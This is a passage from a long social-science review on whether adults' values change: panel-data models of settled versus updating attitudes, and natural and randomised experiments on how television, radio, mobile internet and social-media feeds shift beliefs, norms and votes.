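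This is evidence of an illusion only if the memories are accurate. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, and the panels give some reason to suspect that they do. The average values of older Dutch people hardly changed in 12 years, so a 60-year-old who predicts little change may well be right.

Even if people remembered their past values perfectly, comparing their predictions with their memories would pose a statistical problem. Suppose Maria's score for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next ten years. If a researcher asks her to predict it, her best answer is her present score, because she doesn't know which way it will go. Ten years later, she correctly reports that it has changed by a point. Her predicted and remembered change differ by a point, even though she knew all along how much she would change.

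## Do changes in adulthood last, or do people return to a settled view?

If Maria's score for tradition rises by a point between two surveys, she may keep the new score, as the active updating model predicts, or return to the old one by the next survey, as the settled dispositions model predicts. Researchers need a third survey to tell which happened. Vaisey and Lizardo compared the two models using birth cohorts, and later studies have tested them by following the same people over time.

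### Predicting the third answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote each model as an equation:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

Under active updating, a new influence becomes part of the position a person starts from next time, whereas under settled dispositions its effect is gone by the next interview. The names can mislead, since someone who drifts into a new view because her friends hold it counts as "updating" even if she has learned nothing. Someone with a vague opinion can also count as "settled" while giving a different answer every time, as long as the answers scatter around the same point.

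Suppose a man rates his agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and answers 2 in 2006 and 4 in 2008. Under active updating, the best guess for 2010 is 4, because his 2006 answer adds no information. Under settled dispositions, both answers are equally good clues to his baseline, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one formula:

predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

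The weight φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how much the recent answer counts relative to the older one. The number β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and would be 0 if people answered at random. If the constant is 0 and β is 1, the man's predicted answer is 3 when φ is 0.5, 3.2 when φ is 0.6, and 4 when φ is 1.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 items, the formula did no better with φ free to vary than with φ fixed at 0.5, according to a criterion that penalises extra complexity.

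One of the questions is whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about half (129) would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, are evidence of lasting change.

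That count is too low, because the figure of 129 assumes that nobody changed permanently. If 37 people did, and the other 220 were equally likely to give either answer the third time, then 37 + 110 = 147 people would have repeated the new answer, which is the number who did. But 37 people are still only 1.6 percent of the sample, and φ for this item was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the other items.

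### Which answers change for good?

The survey items with the most lasting change often concern people's behavior or circumstances. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and someone who starts going to church makes friends who expect to see her again. Americans' changes of party were also more lasting than changes in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

Sometimes people's answers change because the subject of the question has changed. Confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch had the highest φ of all. In the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, φ was 0.95, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. In the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout, it was 0.57. People who trusted one president and distrusted the next may have kept the same values.

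All six items on gay rights showed some lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the prominence of the issue and to party leaders changing sides. Support for legalising marijuana was also growing, but individuals showed only weak signs of lasting change, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute that trend mainly to cohort replacement.

Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, uses the same items but compares all three of each person's answers with one another. If changes last, answers two years apart should be more alike than answers four years apart. If people return to a baseline, answers should be equally alike at both intervals. Vaisey and Kiley analysed the three panels separately, which gave them 536 combinations of item and panel. A model in which people return to a baseline ("settled dispositions") fitted best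 in 71 percent of these, and one in which changes last ("active updating") fitted best in 16 percent. The rest were inconclusive.

Settled views were most common on social trust (91 percent of combinations), gender (89 percent) and civil liberties (86 percent). Updating was most common for religious behaviour (50 percent) and social behaviour (41 percent). The data favoured settled views in all three groups for 69 items, but favoured updating in all three groups only for reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

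These results look stronger than the earlier ones partly because of how Vaisey and Kiley divided the data. Rare changes are harder to detect in a third of the sample than in the whole, and the simpler model is selected unless there is enough evidence against it. For 58 items, each model was selected in at least one group, and Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that adding or removing a few people can change which model is selected. Four years is also a short time to observe change, and a model in which neither individuals nor the average changed fit acceptably in 83 percent of cases.

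### What a φ near 0.5 can hide

Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, because an error in one interview doesn't carry over to the next. The effect can be large. Suppose people's true views on a question have a variance of 100 and measurement error adds 50, for a reliability of two-thirds. Suppose also that every real change is permanent, and that these changes add 5 to the variance every two years. φ would then be only 0.53, even though all the real change is active updating.

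In that example, 40 years of small changes would add 100 to the variance, which equals the variance between people at the start. A four-year panel therefore can't reliably distinguish a settled view from one that changes slowly and permanently.

The method also misses any change that everyone shares. If all respondents became one point more concerned about security after an attack and stayed that way, the constant in the formula would absorb the shift and φ would not change. A low φ is therefore evidence against lasting changes in how people rank relative to one another, but it provides little evidence about whether historical events have shifted everyone's values in the same direction.

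### Longer panels and personal trends

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argued that earlier studies had found so little lasting change because their panels were short. He used six long-running panels from Australia, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, with data spanning up to 36 years. He gave each person a trend line:

answer = personal starting level + personal yearly change × years + temporary fluctuation

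A woman who answers 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 4 in seven surveys never moves by more than one point at a time, and twice she moves back down. Over just three surveys, she might seem to be fluctuating around a baseline, but her answers trend upwards over all seven.

*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that the model with personal trends fitted best for 297 of Lersch's 428 items and the settled dispositions model for 112. The other 19 were inconclusive. The active updating model did not fit best for any item, but it was at a disadvantage because its simple form treats every misread question as a permanent change of mind.

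The lasting changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. A person who started at the median and rose by that much would end up ahead of 53 percent of the population. Lersch also found that answers fluctuated substantially from year to year, and that changes varied more among people in younger cohorts.

### From whether to how much

Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, point out that the two sides had similar findings. Kiley and Vaisey had detected some lasting change on about 60 percent of items, and Lersch on about 70 percent. Such counts depend on the data, because even a tiny change becomes detectable with enough people, enough years and a fine enough answer scale. Edelmann and colleagues therefore asked how much of the difference between people comes from lasting change during the panel.

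They combined the earlier studies' data, 609 items from seven panels, and fitted Lersch's trend lines to each item. They split the variation in people's answers into three parts. Stable differences, V(D), are the differences between people's positions at the midpoint of their time in the panel. Personal change, V(C), is the extra variation that the model explains when each person's line can slope. The rest is fluctuation, which includes passing moods and measurement error. The table shows the typical share of each part.

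| Part of the variation in answers | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70 percent |
| Lasting personal change during the panel | 3–8 percent |
| Fluctuation and measurement error | 22–37 percent |

Their main measure, ω (omega), leaves out fluctuation:

ω = V(C) ÷ [V(C) + V(D)]

If stable differences make up 60 percent of the variation and personal change 6 percent, ω is 6 ÷ 66, or 0.09. The actual median across items was 0.094. Half the items fell between 0.053 and 0.139, and the highest was 0.26.

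This measure shows differences that a simple count misses. Kiley and Vaisey had found updating in Americans' confidence in both the press and organised religion, but ω was 0.16 for the press and only 0.05 for religion. It was also 0.05 for same-sex marriage, even though many people were changing their minds about it at the time, because supporters and opponents disagreed so strongly that four years of change was small by comparison. But as Edelmann and colleagues note, even a shift of two percentage points in support can matter a great deal politically.

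Fluctuation is a bigger problem than lasting change for anyone trying to record a person's views, because on average it accounted for more than four times as much of the variation. For most items, the average of several past answers will therefore predict someone's next answer better than the latest one alone.

### Does a small share mean a small change?

ω can be low even when people have moved substantially. If everyone in a panel of five surveys moved steadily by one standard deviation of the stable differences, half of them up and half down, ω would be only 0.11, slightly above the actual median. Yet that shift would be bigger than any of the average changes in the German value panels. ω would be so low because it compares squared distances, and people who move by one standard deviation are never more than half of one from their own midpoint.

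Lersch's average of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years suggests much less movement. Both results could be right if rises and falls partly cancel in his average. Chance also inflates ω, because a run of answers such as 2, 3, 4 can look like a trend when it is only error, especially in a panel with three surveys.

Keskintürk also estimated how much political attitudes change, using data from his study of life events. He fitted a separate trend to each person's answers and measured how far it moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The median movement was 0.14, a third of the trends moved by more than 0.25, and nearly a tenth moved by more than 0.50. These figures are probably too high, because half of the people had given six answers or fewer, and with so few answers an unusual first or last one can tilt the trend. They still suggest that a sizeable minority of adults change their political views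 considerably, even if most don't.

Change also seems to build up over time. Edelmann and colleagues calculated ω for 249 items with and without each person's last survey. For all but a few items, ω was higher when that survey was included, as we would expect if small changes last. A median from panels of very different lengths therefore can't be read as a limit on how much people change in a lifetime.

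### When did the stable differences arise?

The large share for stable differences doesn't show that childhood fixes people's views, because V(D) covers everything that happened to people before they joined the panels, which include people aged 18 to 79. If a woman became much more religious at 40 and joined a panel at 60, her change counts as a stable difference. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that V(D) includes such changes, but still conclude that differences on many topics come mainly from childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. Their measure can't show that, because it doesn't separate a view formed at 15 from one formed at 45.

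Comparing age groups provides more direct evidence. Among the 108 items on which Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change, 22 differed consistently by age. On 14 of these, people aged about 30 or younger changed more. For some, including social trust and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, there was no sign of lasting change after 30. On the other eight, older people changed more. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because the question had become a practical one for older people. The remaining 86 items showed no consistent difference by age, so most views that change at all are not especially changeable in early adulthood.

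Education may matter too. Edelmann and colleagues found a lower ω among college graduates than among non-graduates on more than 80 percent of the American items, though most of the differences were below two percentage points. They suggest that college may "crystallize" people's outlook. But graduates also differ from non-graduates in age and social class, and the comparison doesn't separate these from the effect of college.

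Straight trend lines can also count lasting change as fluctuation. If someone answers 2 three times and then 4 three times, a straight line captures about three-quarters of the variation, and the rest counts as fluctuation. If someone answers 2, 2, 4, 4, 2, 2 in surveys held every three years, the best line is flat, so all of the movement counts as fluctuation even though the person held the second view for several years. Another version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, covering 610 items, addresses change that doesn't follow a straight line and also concludes that personal change explains only a small share of the systematic differences.

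Small effects don't show what causes the changes either. Keskintürk argues that both sides expect adults to change little, one because people's views have settled and the other because most adults' jobs, families and friends stay much the same from year to year. If the second explanation is right, the stability could disappear when many people's circumstances change at once.

### Are values more settled than attitudes?

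Most of the items in these studies measure attitudes, behaviour or how people see their own lives. The few that come close to values don't clearly support the idea that values are more stable because they are less tied to current events. In Edelmann and colleagues' results for British panel members, ω is 0.20 for the importance of good friends, 0.19 for money, 0.16 for being independent and 0.10 for having children, all above the median for the 609 items. For the importance of religion to Australians, ω is 0.05, well below the median.

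Comparisons between single items are rough, because items with more answer options tend to have a higher ω. People may also rate money as more important when they are short of it, without changing what they want from life. Still, Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change in whether Americans think children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, which is close to Schwartz's contrast between conformity and self-direction.

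Panels that measure Schwartz's values directly also suggest a mixture of the two models. In the Dutch panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed, Leijen and colleagues found that rank-order correlations were somewhat lower over twelve years than between consecutive surveys. If everyone had kept returning to a fixed baseline, the correlations should not have fallen as the interval grew.

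## Have radio and television changed values?

If adults' views stay stable because their circumstances do, television could have changed those views, because within a generation it changed how whole populations spent their evenings. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) reports that the share of Brazilian households with a television rose from 8 percent in 1970 to 81 percent in 1991. This rapid spread makes countries like Brazil a good place to look for evidence that mass media can speed up value change.

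### Comparing heavy and light viewers

According to cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner began to develop in the late 1960s, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Someone who watches crime dramas every night should therefore overestimate the risk of being attacked. Researchers usually test the theory by asking people how much they watch and comparing the views of heavy and light viewers. Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined five decades of such research in a 2021 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.1, which means that viewing accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

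Television may not have caused even that 1 percent, because people choose how much they watch. In a 1983 survey used in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017), Italians without a job watched 3.3 hours a day and those with a job watched 2.4. Less educated Italians also watched more. In rural India, viewing rose with income and education, according to *All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018). Differences between heavy and light viewers may therefore partly reflect employment, education or income. Attitudes can also affect viewing, since people who are afraid of crime may stay at home and watch more television. Researchers can adjust for jobs and schooling, but not for differences that nobody measured.

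### Places that got the signal at different times

Better evidence comes from comparing places that got television early with places that got it late, because people choose whether to watch but rarely choose when a nearby transmitter starts working.

In one hypothetical village, 60 percent of women say that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. A year after cable television arrives, 50 percent say so. In a second hypothetical village, which has no cable, the figure falls from 58 to 55 percent.

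effect of cable = (50 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −7 percentage points

As in Keskintürk's study of life events, comparing changes removes the effects of lasting differences between the two villages, such as religion, and of anything that affected both, such as national news. The calculation assumes that the first village would also have changed by 3 points without cable. That assumption would be wrong if cable companies went first to villages that were already changing faster, so researchers check whether the places had started to diverge before the signal came.

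Even a sound comparison of this kind measures only the effect of getting television a few years earlier. If television also changes the whole country, for example because politicians everywhere adapt to it, both villages change, and the difference between them does not include that effect.

### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy to reduce births. During those years the network Rede Globo spread across the country. Families in its evening soap operas, or *novelas*, were much smaller than in real life. In 115 *novelas* from 1965 to 1999, 72 percent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 percent had one.

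La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea compared 3,475 areas as Globo's television signal reached them. In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.6 percentage points lower, or 6 percent of the average. Two extra years of schooling lowered it by about as much.

The timing supports a causal explanation. Fertility began to fall faster only after Globo arrived, and an area's future access to the signal didn't predict its current births. Brazilian governments also gave broadcasting licences to political allies, so the order in which areas got Globo probably had little to do with birth rates.

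The content of Globo's programmes also seems to matter. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after characters in that year's *novelas*, and Globo's effect on fertility was strongest among women close in age to the main female characters. A rival network, which broadcast imported Mexican and American programmes, had no significant effect on fertility. If television had reduced births just by giving couples something else to do in the evening, the rival network should have reduced them too.

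Still, the effect was small compared with the national decline. Birth rates halved between 1970 and 1991, and a 6 percent reduction everywhere would explain roughly a tenth of that. The census also recorded only births, which can change without a change in values. A mother who still puts her family first, as she always has, may have two children instead of four because she now thinks that two will have better lives.

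### Cable television in Indian villages

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, did ask women for their views, using a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian communities, nearly all of them villages, repeated every year from 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of these communities during the survey, 91 had it throughout, and 68 never got it. Interviewers asked women whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she cooks badly or neglects the children. Where cable arrived, the average number of situations in which women accepted a beating fell by 0.16 within the year. Women there also reported more say in household decisions and less preference for sons.

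Iversen and Palmer-Jones could reproduce most of these results with the original data and code, but found several weaknesses:

- **One misdescribed question.** The study described one of the six situations as a wife's parents failing to provide money or jewellery. Interviewers had actually asked about a wife who took household money for herself. About 80 percent of women in Tamil Nadu accepted a beating in that case, compared with 3 percent who accepted one over money or jewellery in a national survey. Without this item, the fall shrinks to 0.11 and is only marginally significant.
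- **No rise in complete rejection.** The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations did not change.
- **No effect without schooling.** Among women with some education, the number of situations fell by 0.32. Among women with none, who made up 54 percent of the sample, it fell by only about 0.06.
- **Few villages.** With only 21 villages changing status, the study had little power to detect effects of a realistic size, so a significant result is more likely to be a fluke.

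The difference by education was the opposite in Brazil, where Globo had its largest effect on poorer and less educated women. One reason may be that *novelas* reached every social class, while uneducated Indian women often didn't watch television. Even in villages with cable, only 38 percent of uneducated women without a set at home watched every week.

A large audience isn't enough either. Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite *Hum Log*, a soap opera that India broadcast in 1984 and 1985 to promote women's equality and other social causes. It drew audience ratings of 90 percent in northern India, but viewers became no more aware of women's issues. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also mention a 2014 study by Ting, Ao and Lin that supports a link between television and better status for rural Indian women, though it couldn't show how fast the change came. Overall, cable probably did shift some educated women's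 answers, but the evidence is much weaker than in Brazil.

### Entertainment television and Italian voters

In Italy, researchers could follow the effects of commercial television for more than twenty years. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up the network Mediaset in the early 1980s. About half the population could receive it well by 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990. Until 1991 Mediaset broadcast only entertainment, such as foreign series, cartoons and quiz shows, and no news. Berlusconi founded a political party, Forza Italia, shortly before the 1994 election.

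Mediaset had reached richer areas first, so a simple comparison of early and late towns would mislead. Durante and colleagues instead used differences in signal strength caused by terrain, since a hill can block the signal to one of two towns equally far from a transmitter. They calculated each town's signal strength in 1985 and what it would have been without obstacles, then compared nearby towns with the same unobstructed strength. After these adjustments, signal strength was unrelated to how towns had voted between 1976 and 1992, but it was related to how they voted from 1994 on. The table shows how many percentage points Forza Italia gained for each standard deviation of extra signal strength in 1985.

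| Election | 1994 | 1996 | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra votes for Forza Italia (points) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

All the figures except the one for 2013 are statistically significant. The effects are small, but they come from only about three extra years of entertainment television. Durante and colleagues estimate that without Mediaset's entertainment in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have won about 1.5 points less in 1994, and the right would have won 18 fewer seats.

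A vote for Berlusconi doesn't show that someone's values had moved to the right. In 2013 the towns with early access gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party that people generally saw as left-leaning, led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo. Like Berlusconi's party, it had a populist style and a leader who was good on television.

Survey data suggest that the channels influenced older and younger people in different ways. People who were at least 55 in 1985 became loyal viewers, and after 1991 many of them watched the channels' news, which favoured Berlusconi. People who were under 10 in 1985 scored lower in numeracy and literacy as adults if their town had a strong signal. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to an association. A weaker interest in public life is closer to a change of values than a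 vote is. But these adults may have been less interested because they found politics harder to follow, not because they cared less about other people.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck assigned programmes at random, which avoided the problem of who gets a signal first. She ran the study in Rwanda in 2004 and 2005, ten years after the genocide of the Tutsi minority. A new radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), was about two communities whose conflict resembled the one between Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

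Paluck paired 12 communities and chose 40 adults from each community. In every pair, one community listened to *Musekeweya* and the other to a soap opera about health. Research assistants visited every month for a year and played four episodes each time. The participants listened in groups, as Rwandans usually do.

At the end, the two groups hardly differed in their personal beliefs about the programme's messages. Listeners to *Musekeweya* were no more likely to think that mass violence grows out of small acts, or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, although the programme taught that they can.

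Listeners' answers about social norms, meaning what people do or should do, changed more. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. Someone with a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 percent chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*.

Behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, the research team gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and quietly recorded how people decided to share them. Usually someone proposed handing everything to the local authority. People raised seven dissenting opinions in total across the six communities that had followed *Musekeweya*, compared with one across the six that had followed the health programme.

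Paluck concludes that media may reduce prejudiced behaviour more effectively by changing perceived norms than by changing beliefs. The evidence that behaviour changed is convincing, but the distinction between norms and beliefs is less clear. Her study counts the statement that "I advise my children" to marry within the group as a norm, although it also expresses the speaker's own attitude. Responses to the item most clearly about other people, whether there is mistrust in the community, did not change significantly. Some of the belief items also had little room to rise, such as agreement that marriage between groups brings peace, which was already about 3.6 out of 4.

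### Changed behaviour, changed norms and changed values

The Rwandan experiment helps to separate three meanings of "value change": a change in behaviour, in beliefs about what others accept, and in values themselves. A farmer might always have wanted peace with his neighbours but kept quiet at meetings because he thought that others would disapprove of dissent. After a year of listening with his neighbours to radio characters who speak out, he might speak out too. His behaviour and his belief about what others accept would have changed, but his values would not, and he might fall silent again if his neighbours began to punish dissent.

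Norms can also make people act against their values. Before and during the genocide, another Rwandan station, RTLM, encouraged hatred and violence against Tutsis, and an international court convicted its founders. Paluck cites scholars who argue that many killers acted because authorities, peers and the media had made killing seem acceptable and necessary, rather than out of personal prejudice.

The three outcomes don't always change together. In another Indian study that Iversen and Palmer-Jones mention, a film about a public employment scheme improved people's perceptions but didn't change what they did. The answers about wife-beating are ambiguous for a similar reason. A woman who tells an interviewer that beating is wrong may have changed her mind, or may have learned from television that city people disapprove of it.

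To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask people privately about their own values and their neighbours' views, and ask again after the broadcasts had ended. None of these four studies used a questionnaire like Schwartz's. Rokeach, whose lists of values Schwartz started from, co-wrote *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984), which is about using television to influence belief and behaviour.

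### How fast, and for how long?

Broadcasting can change behaviour faster than generational replacement could. *Musekeweya* had its effects within a year, and in India women's survey answers changed the year cable arrived. This fits Vaisey and Lizardo's expectation that beliefs about what others think respond quickly to current conditions. But the Indian survey covered only three years, and Paluck did not test whether the new norms outlasted the experiment.

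The Brazilian and Italian studies cover much longer periods. La Ferrara and colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 and tracked births for up to ten years after Globo reached an area. In Italy, early access to Mediaset still affected votes in 2008, and generational replacement helped preserve the effect. Children who were under 10 in 1985 reached voting age from 1994 on, as the oldest viewers were dying. Durante and colleagues estimate that the two groups together made up about 20 percent of voters throughout. So television influenced some voters at once and others only ten or more years later.

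If people are most open to influence when young, the effects should be largest among the young, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Italy, a stronger signal raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who had been under 10 and by 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older, but there was no significant effect at the ages in between. Durante and colleagues point out that these two groups watched the most television. Viewing time can't be the whole explanation, though, because heavy viewers were almost as common among people aged 10 to 24 (16 percent) as among those 55 or older (17 percent).

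Globo had no significant effect on births among Brazilian women aged 15 to 24. It lowered births by 8 percent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 percent among those aged 35 to 44, mainly because women stopped having children sooner. In India, Jensen and Oster found somewhat larger effects among older people in an earlier version of their study, though not consistently. So age seems to matter less than whether a programme bears on a decision the viewer faces, such as whether to have another child.

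## Has the internet made values change faster?

Brazil's *novelas* showed the whole country the same small families, whereas the internet gives each user different material, some from the other side of the world and some chosen to match what the user already likes. People who say the internet has changed values may therefore mean that going online changes what a person cares about, that whole societies now change faster, or that groups within a society are moving apart. Any one of these could be true without the others. If the internet made half the population more traditional and the other half equally less so, it would change individuals and split the society without moving the average.

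The pace of change is the change in a population's percentage (or average score) per decade:

pace = (later percentage − earlier percentage) ÷ decades between them

American support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points between 1996 and 2022, a rate of 17 points per decade, then fell 6 points over the next four years, a rate of 15 points per decade. The internet has made values change faster if such shifts, in either direction, are faster than they would have been without it.

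### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) examines what happens when the internet arrives, using Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. During those years, phone companies were building 3G networks, the first that let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. Coverage reached different regions of a country in different years, so the researchers could compare regions with and without 3G, much as others had compared Indian villages with and without cable television.

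In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access during the decade. As a result, confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no access to full access would lower confidence by about 6 points.

The evidence that 3G caused the fall is good. Confidence did not start to drop before the networks arrived. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change. Guriev and colleagues also got the same result when they predicted how fast networks would spread from how often lightning strikes a region. Lightning causes power surges, which make networks more expensive to run.

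But confidence in a government is an attitude rather than a value, and people seem to have changed it because they learned new facts. Confidence fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. A woman who has always hated corruption may lose confidence in her government when she reads on her phone that ministers take bribes, even though her values haven't changed.

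In Europe, a decade of 3G expansion also reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. It raised the share of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. This looks more like anger at established politicians than a move towards the values of the left or the right.

Earlier forms of internet access had different effects. Guriev and colleagues cite studies of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in which broadband at first lowered voter turnout, because people used it for entertainment and paid less attention to politics. In Italy, broadband began to help the populist Five Star Movement only after 2008, when social media had appeared. So a finding about the internet may hold only for the way people used it at the time.

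### What people filter out

In *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued that several barriers protect national cultures from foreign media. Some people can't afford access, and some governments restrict imports or censor the news. Even people with full access have usually learned their values from family and neighbours first, and those values shape how they interpret what they see.

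An experiment in China supports part of this argument. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, partly because they had little interest in it. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, with lasting changes in their beliefs and political attitudes.

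These outcomes were again beliefs and attitudes rather than values. Studies that measure people's values directly, before and after they first go online, are hard to find. It is probably too late to start one in rich countries, where almost all adults have already used the internet.

### Taking social media away

People choose how much time to spend on social media, as they do with television, so comparing heavy and light users proves little about its effects. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran a series of randomised experiments with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block the results, but the project's independent observer said it influenced which questions the researchers asked (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

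Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to deactivate their accounts. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two experiments with the feed, the stream of posts each user sees. One showed posts chronologically instead of ranking them by algorithm, and the other removed reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that removed political advertisements.

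| What changed | Users in the study | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No significant change in polarisation |
| Posts in order of time | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change in polarisation |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No change in polarisation |
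| Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable change on eight measures |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable change in polarisation or views of the candidates |

These experiments measured attitudes to policies and candidates, and "affective polarisation" (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), but none of them measured values.

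The deactivation experiment was the most drastic, but the comparison group also stayed off for the first week, so the results show the effect of only about five extra weeks away. Facebook users who deactivated also spent some of the time they saved on other social media. Fewer than one in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the sample, and people willing to give up Facebook for $150 may be those it affects least.

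Deactivating Facebook for five weeks in 2020 lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, but the effect was not significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from zero to a fall of 0.062. They also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so a fall of 0.062 would reverse about three years of growth. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a significant fall of 0.10 standard deviations in polarisation over policy issues. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because people were hearing so much about politics elsewhere.

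### Changing the feed on X

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, and the researchers ran both without the company's help. In summer 2023, users could choose between a chronological feed and one that X's algorithm selected and ranked. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks.

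Among people who had used the time-ordered feed, switching to the algorithm made political attitudes more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on those who had been using it. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about their opponents.

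Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after they switched it off, so they still saw the posts. If Facebook works in a similar way, the 2020 experiments could not have undone its algorithm's earlier effects. However, the people who switched the algorithm on differed from those who switched it off. They belonged to the quarter of users who had avoided X's default feed, and may have reacted more strongly for other reasons.

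In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only part of the feed. They recruited 1,256 American users in summer 2024 to install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds for a week.

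On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than users whose feeds stayed the same, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of change in the country as a whole, which implies a pace of about 7 degrees per decade.

A year of such posts would not necessarily have 52 times the effect of a week. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the feelings lasted. The posts also made users angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect did not appear in the final survey.

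Social media can evidently change opinions about current events and feelings about opponents within weeks, but these changes don't necessarily reflect a change in values. For example, someone who sees many posts about crime may want the government to prioritize it because she has always cared about security and now thinks crime is rising.

### Do whole societies change faster?

A new technology can change opinion permanently but speed up change only while it is spreading. Suppose confidence in government was already falling by 1 point per decade when 3G arrived. With the average effect that Guriev and colleagues found, it would fall by 3.5 points during the decade in which the network spread. Once everyone was connected, the pace would return to 1 point per decade, unless the effect of being online kept growing.

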